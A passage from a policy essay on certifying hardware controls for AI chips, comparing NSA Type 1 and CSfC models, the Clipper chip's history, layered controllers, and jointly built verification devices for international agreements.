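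Open-source designs would let each government do its own examination. Publishing the design is fairly straightforward for the guarantee processor, which is small and need not contain the chipmaker's trade secrets, but it is harder for the enclosure. IBM and Private Machines publish little about their tamper protection, which Petrie and Aarne attribute to a common practice in hardware security of relying partly on secrecy. The flexHEG overview calls for a fully open design, but a published map of the tamper sensors would also help an owner drill between them.

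Governments that distrust each other might not need a common certifier. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table of the devices' public keys, so others can check whether the tables agree. A treaty could then recognize only devices that appear in every table. But each government would need inspectors at the factory. Most leading AI chips come from Taiwan, where the presence of official Chinese inspectors would be very hard to negotiate.

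## Arguments for applying each model to AI chip controls

One published text applies both NSA models to AI hardware, but not to controls on a chip's owner. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what an AI company would need to protect its models from the world's most capable spies. They assume an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Where a company links two secure sites, their draft standard requires at least two network encryptors in series, from different suppliers. They cite NSA's CSfC handbook for this "Rule of Two".

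They also call Type 1 a higher standard than level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the minimum they set for each encryptor, and say that Type 1 devices may be preferable if the government will cooperate. They leave open whether level 3 is sufficient against such an attacker, and are unsure whether any long-distance link can be secure enough, even with several encryptors in series. For now, the draft forbids direct network links between the areas that hold the most sensitive models, so a company would have to move large amounts of data between them on encrypted storage devices.

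The company in that standard is protecting its own secrets and wants the encryptors to work. Nobody appears to have published a similar argument for controls that a chip's owner might want to defeat. This section therefore draws on the documented features of Type 1 and CSfC, and on the flexHEG proposals.

### The case for certifying one complete device

The argument for a Type 1 approach has three premises:

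1. The chip's owner is a physical adversary, with years of access to the device.
2. Type 1 certification examines tamper resistance and manufacture, while CSfC leaves most physical protection to the customer.
3. The people who rely on the control need one accountable body to vouch for the whole device.

If all three hold, an authority like NSA should examine the guarantee processor and its enclosure together, from design through manufacturing, and issue a single certificate.

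The owner is an adversary for any rule that the owner would profit from breaking. This also makes Type 1 an awkward fit, because its custody rules assume an authorized holder. The encryptor in the Army truck has a named custodian and a crew who will try to keep its key from the enemy and report its loss. A chip's owner may do neither, so in Type 1 terms a controlled AI chip is like an encryptor that has been in enemy hands since the day of delivery.

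Some NSA-certified equipment is meant for places without a custodian. General Dynamics Mission Systems says its TACLANE-C175N has features approved for unmanned operations, including one called "Render Useless Zeroize". However, erasing the keys hinders the owner of an AI chip less than it hinders someone who captures an encryptor to read its traffic, because the owner wants the chip's computing power, which could survive the loss of every key.

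Petrie and Aarne therefore consider ways to destroy the chip itself, such as discharging large capacitors through its circuits, which designers could add without changing the main chip. Public documents do not show whether NSA's evaluators have tested anything similar. Petrie and Aarne mention rumors of private US government projects with physical defenses more advanced than commercial ones.

The claim about tamper resistance is also weaker because NSA keeps its pass marks secret. A housing that resists attack for a day may be good enough for a lost encryptor if the other stations can replace their shared key by then, but a chip's housing may have to resist for years. Even a device that had passed NSA's existing tests might therefore need new tests.

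Another objection is that certification is too slow for AI chips, since Nvidia now introduces a new generation about once a year. If an evaluation started when a chip went on sale and took 18 months, the certificate would arrive six months after the next generation. But on Epoch AI's estimate, the older chip would then stay useful for frontier development for another 2.2 to 3.4 years. The delay would do more damage if the law required a certificate before sale, because the manufacturer could lose 18 months of sales.

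Evaluators could shorten the wait by starting during design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives lead times of one to three years for hardware added to existing chips and two to five years for new chips. Much of an 18-month evaluation could fit into that time.

Reusing the control across chip generations would help more. Petrie and Aarne note that an interlock can treat the AI chip as a black box, so one certified design might serve several generations. But the interlock would have to support faster links, so a manufacturer that redesigned an H100 interlock for Rubin's NVLink, which is four times as fast, would probably need a new certificate.

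The argument for one accountable body is strongest within a single country. General Dynamics Mission Systems, which sells certified products, points out that organizations using CSfC have to accept the risks of their own solutions, whereas NSA has tested and verified each certified product. If a control with parts from three suppliers failed, each supplier could blame the other two, but a regulator could hold a single certifier responsible.

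This advantage can become a handicap across borders. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create an entity that all major powers would trust to inspect AI development and enforce rules on it. If the criteria were also secret, a foreign buyer could not check whether the evaluator had tested for the right things. A civilian agency could publish its criteria and still examine the device as closely as NSA would, but owners would then learn which attacks the laboratory had tried.

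### The Clipper chip

NSA once designed a chip that had to enforce a condition on its own users. In 1992, AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls with a public algorithm. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so they persuaded AT&T to switch to a chip that NSA had hurriedly planned. The government announced this "Clipper chip" in April 1993.

Clipper used Skipjack, a secret NSA algorithm, inside tamper-resistant hardware. At the start of each call, it sent a copy of the call's key in a form the government could unlock. Two agencies would each hold half of the secret needed to unlock it, an arrangement called key escrow. The user got strong encryption on the condition that investigators with a warrant could still listen. A guarantee processor would similarly have to impose a condition that its owner might want to escape.

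In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) describes testing the key escrow system as a researcher at AT&T. NSA invited him to its headquarters, gave him samples of a newer card with the same escrow features, and agreed that he could publish his findings. In 1994, he reported that a modified device could use Skipjack to communicate with ordinary escrowed devices while preventing the government from recovering its keys.

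Blaze found the weakness in the part that enforced the rule, so he did not have to break the cipher or open the chip. Clipper was not a Type 1 encryptor, and the public record does not show how closely NSA examined its escrow features. Still, the case suggests that an agency can be very good at ciphers and tamper resistance without being equally good at stopping owners from evading a rule. An outsider found the problem about a year after the announcement, so a certifier of AI chip controls would do well to give samples to outside researchers before the chips go on sale.

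Clipper also failed commercially. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with it. A government plan published by EPIC (1993), a privacy group, called for AT&T to make 9,000 devices at about $1,000 each, roughly half the price of the secure telephones the FBI was buying. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government was the only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* puts the initial cost of a programmed chip at $26, a small part of the device's price, and describes the project as defunct by 1996.

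Blaze thinks key escrow would probably have failed even without the flaw. The government's database of keys would have attracted spies, and Clipper required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free.

In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin attribute the end of the policy mainly to the technology industry's argument that foreign customers would reject escrowed products. Their evidence is suggestive but thin, since just over a fifth of the 55 people they asked for interviews agreed. The interviewees also disagreed. Richard George, a former technical director at NSA, thought court rulings were the main driver. Stewart Baker, NSA's former general counsel, said that "nobody looked too closely" at the industry's claim. Foreign opposition did exist, however. The European Commission explicitly rejected key escrow in October 1997.

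Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published during the H20 dispute, uses the Clipper chip to argue against built-in controls on AI chips. It calls Clipper a policy and technical failure and argues that kill switches would create single points of failure. Nvidia has a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, and the comparison is only partly fair. People who disliked Clipper could use free software instead, but nobody can download a substitute for an AI chip. Unlike Clipper, a guarantee processor also would not need to give any government a copy of the owner's encryption keys.

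Two of Clipper's problems would remain. The keys that sign licenses and rule changes would be as tempting a target as the escrow database. Foreign buyers could turn to other suppliers. Jarvis and Martin cite a 1998 advisory report that found US encryption policy had helped competitors in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel. Mandatory controls on American AI chips could similarly help Chinese chipmakers.

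### The case for two commercial layers

Nvidia's post recommends "defense in depth", in which several safeguards overlap so that no single flaw can compromise a system. The same idea could support applying CSfC to AI chips, since an attacker would have to defeat two controls. Commercial laboratories could also keep pace with new chips, and outsiders could check the public requirements.

The openness of Commercial Solutions for Classified would be an advantage. NSA invites comments on its approved capability packages and publishes drafts with forms for suggesting changes. If a package for AI chips didn't mention debugging connectors, a university researcher or a foreign government could notice. But a foreign government would also want the classified risk assessment, since it would list the attacks that the design does not stop.

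Commercial laboratories could keep pace only once they had requirements to test against. No protection profile for a guarantee processor appears to exist, and all five of NSA's capability packages are about keeping data secret. Somebody would have to turn a claim such as "all traffic passes through the guarantee processor" into tests that two laboratories would carry out in the same way. Chipmakers would have to help, but they would have a reason to oppose the expensive tests. For the first generation of devices, a single authority writing requirements for one design might well be faster.

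A more serious objection to the claim that an attacker must defeat two controls is that the owner holds both of them. Suppose a data center has two boxes from different manufacturers between its AI chips and the outside network. The owner can run a cable around both. Even if the inner box is permanently attached to the chip, the owner can remove the outer one and attack the inner one directly. CSfC prevents this by having the customer guard the gray network, but under AI chip controls the customer is the attacker.

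The signed statements that CSfC accepts would not help, since they are reliable only if the operator is honest. Thiergart and colleagues question whether it gives meaningful assurance when a company's own security chief certifies a building, even if the company is protecting its own secrets.

The obvious remedy is to put both controls in one tamper-resistant enclosure, but then they share the enclosure's weaknesses. Suppose that the owner has a 5% chance of breaking the enclosure, which would defeat everything inside it. Otherwise, the owner has a 10% chance of defeating each controller from outside, and the two chances are independent. The total risk with one controller is:

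0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%

With two controllers, it is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10² = 5.95%

The second controller helps a lot, but no number of further controllers could bring the risk below 5%. At that point, the certifier would get more from a stronger enclosure than from a third controller. (These figures are invented.)

### When layering works for enforcement

Layered encryption protects a secret almost automatically, because if an attacker removes the outer layer, the inner one still encrypts the message. Adding a second controller to a chip does not automatically protect a rule in the same way. If an attacker disables one controller, the other may still monitor the chip but be unable to stop a violation.

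For layering to carry over to enforcement, both controllers must lie on every path into and out of the chip, and each must be able to block the work alone. Suppose the 10,000-chip training run from the licensing example needs fresh permission every hour from a controller made by company A and another made by company B. An owner who takes over A's controller still cannot run the job without B's permission. If either permission were enough, the owner could defeat whichever controller was easier, so adding a second one would make the chip less secure.

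Being able to block valid work has a cost. If each controller wrongly stops valid work 1% of the time, independently of the other, the pair does so with probability:

1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

The table compares this arrangement with three others. It assumes the owner has a 10% chance of defeating each controller and that failures are independent.

| Arrangement | Owner defeats the control | Valid work wrongly stopped |
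|---|---|---|
| One controller | 10% | 1% |
| Two controllers, and both must permit the work | 1% | 1.99% |
| Two controllers, and either can permit the work | 19% | 0.01% |
| Three controllers, and two must permit the work | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Three controllers with a majority vote look like a good compromise, since they rarely stop valid work and are still much harder to defeat than one, but they require three independent manufacturers. If the controllers' mistakes were correlated, adding controllers would provide less protection but also cause fewer extra false stops. Two controllers that always made the same mistakes would provide the same protection as one and stop valid work equally often.

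False stops add up quickly across a cluster. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips has its own controller, each controller wrongly blocks its chip once in a million days, and one blocked chip stops the whole job. A 90-day training run would have about a 59% chance of at least one false stop. With two such controllers per chip, the chance would rise to about 83%. The developer could usually restart from saved work, so each stop might waste only an hour. False stops would do far more harm if the controllers destroyed chips instead of pausing them. A sensible design would therefore let either controller pause the chip, and reserve destruction for strong evidence that someone had breached the enclosure.

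Thiergart and colleagues face the same problem with encryptors that cut a link when they fail, and list the choice of backup equipment for these encryptors as an open question. They also reproduce the government's guidance on diverse equipment, which warns that the added complexity can lead to mistakes and unauthorized configurations.

Two controllers are more likely to fail independently if they work in different ways. In addition to encryption and monitoring, Thiergart and colleagues require a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the area where a company keeps its models. With a limit of one megabit per second, a thief who had every password would still need about 93 days to copy out a one-terabyte model. The limiter does not have to recognize stolen data, so tricks that fool the monitoring software would not affect it.

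Rules on training could be enforced similarly, with one controller counting the chip's computation and another limiting the number of chips that can exchange data. Petrie and colleagues suggest a maximum cluster size as a minimal rule for small-scale uses. An owner who fooled the computation counter still could not connect more chips, so a very large unlicensed run would require two different attacks. The limit would do little to stop a patient owner who could train on a small cluster for a long time.

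### A lighter certificate with public algorithms

One hybrid of the two models would copy NSA's CHVP category, which covers certified encryptors that use public algorithms and have lighter handling rules. A single authority would closely examine the guarantee processor and enclosure, but the owner could ship, store and install the chips much like other valuable computers.

The comparison with the CHVP fails at an important point, because most of the lighter rules apply only while a device has no key. A guarantee processor uses its private key to prove its identity, so it needs that key from the day it leaves the factory. If the authority copied the CHVP rules exactly, every working chip would fall under the strict rules.

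A better reason for light handling is that a guarantee processor's private key identifies only one device, while an encryptor may share its key with a whole network. If inspectors found that an owner had opened a chip, the regulator could stop accepting reports signed with that chip's key without affecting the other chips. The regulator would need a reliable list of device identities and regular contact with the chips, but not a cleared custodian in every data center. The session keys that chips share within a cluster would still be a weakness.

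This mixture would suit a domestic regulator, or exports to close allies, reasonably well. It would give little assurance to a buyer who distrusted the certifying government. That buyer could check the mathematics of the public algorithms, but not whether the authority had overlooked or permitted a backdoor.

### Two commercial controllers in a certified enclosure

Another combination would apply each model to a different part of the device. One authority would examine the enclosure as thoroughly as the NSA examines a Type 1 encryptor. Inside the enclosure, the chip could run only if two controllers from different manufacturers both permitted it. Commercial laboratories would test the controllers against a public protection profile, and the manufacturers could patch them quickly.

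This puts the closest examination where a single failure would defeat both controllers. In the earlier example, the enclosure accounted for 5 of the 5.95 percentage points of risk. If a closer examination cut the enclosure's risk from 5% to 1%, the total would fall to about 2%, whereas perfect controllers would only reduce it to 5%.

The proposal also fits the flexHEG design fairly well. Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure and the guarantee processor to work separately, partly because different parties may need to make them. They also say that larger enclosures are easier to deploy because they do not have to fit a particular chip so tightly. If the enclosure matched a standard rack, the authority might be able to certify it once and let chipmakers change its contents, as long as heat and wiring stayed within agreed limits.

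The device would need a third component that releases the chip only when both controllers permit it. An owner who defeated this component would not have to defeat either controller. It should therefore be as simple as possible, perhaps a small fixed circuit with no software to update, and the authority should examine it together with the enclosure.

Speed is another difficulty. If both controllers encrypted all of an H100's NVLink traffic, the work would equal about 6.8% of the chip's computing power, double the earlier figure for one controller. Having only one controller encrypt the traffic after both had inspected it would take less computation and still enforce the rule, but secrecy would then depend on a single layer.

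The main uncertainty is whether anyone can build an enclosure that deserves this much trust, given Petrie and Aarne's doubts about today's best enclosures. The mixture looks promising against a company, but its strength against a government would depend mostly on the part that is hardest to evaluate in public.

### Layers from rival governments

A more ambitious version would have rival governments supply the controllers. For example, a chip could have an American controller and a Chinese one, and both would have to permit a large training run. Neither government would need to trust the other's controller to enforce the rule, because its own could block the run. A single corrupt employee or secret backdoor would also be unlikely to compromise both controllers.

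Baker suggested something slightly similar for key escrow in his interview with Jarvis and Martin. He said keys for products sold in Turkey could have stayed there under the control of Turkish courts. Local control might have made Clipper easier to sell abroad. Local control alone would not be enough for an arms-control rule, because a government might let its own companies cheat, so the foreign controller must also be able to block the work.

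That power is also the main drawback. Either government could stop the other's chips at any time, which is the kill switch that Chinese officials feared in the H20. Adding a controller from a third country and requiring a majority vote would prevent any one government from stopping the chips alone. But two allied governments could then outvote the other, so the choice of third country would be hard to negotiate.

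A rival's controller could also be used to spy. It would need access to enough of the training run to check it, and might send out the model or its keys. The host government could put its own controller outermost and allow only short reports in a fixed format. If the foreign controller could send just one "yes" or "no" a day, at a fixed time, leaking a 256-bit key through those answers would take at least 256 days.

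Nuclear arms control has a partial precedent for this. In 2007, Britain and Norway began studying how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm the dismantling of another country's warhead. The inspectors would need evidence that a sealed container held the right material, but could not be allowed to learn how the weapon worked. The two countries jointly designed an information barrier, a device that measures gamma rays from the container, compares them with agreed criteria and displays only a pass or a fail. In a 2009 exercise, they used radioactive cobalt in place of weapons material.

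The host needs to know that such a device leaks nothing, and the inspector needs to know that the host has not rigged it to display a pass. Simple parts and a joint design let both sides examine everything. They can also build several identical copies, choose one at random for the inspection, and let the inspectors take another apart. Unlike giving each government its own controller, this approach requires both sides to trust the same device, but it avoids giving either side a private device inside the other's equipment.

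*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers similar methods for AI hardware whose designer one side distrusts, including scanning random samples of chips and having both sides take reference measurements together. Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a processor both sides trust may be hard to design and has little precedent.

The British and Norwegian device had a much simpler task than a guarantee processor would. It only had to measure a stationary container while inspectors from both sides stood beside it. A guarantee processor would have to monitor trillions of bits per second for years, usually with no inspector present, and might also have to stop the work. There would also be far more devices to build and check. If each of 3 million chips had its own jointly built controller, the governments would have to agree on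 all 3 million controllers. One controller per 72-chip rack would reduce that to about 42,000, but each rack would then need its own enclosure to keep the owner away from the connections inside.
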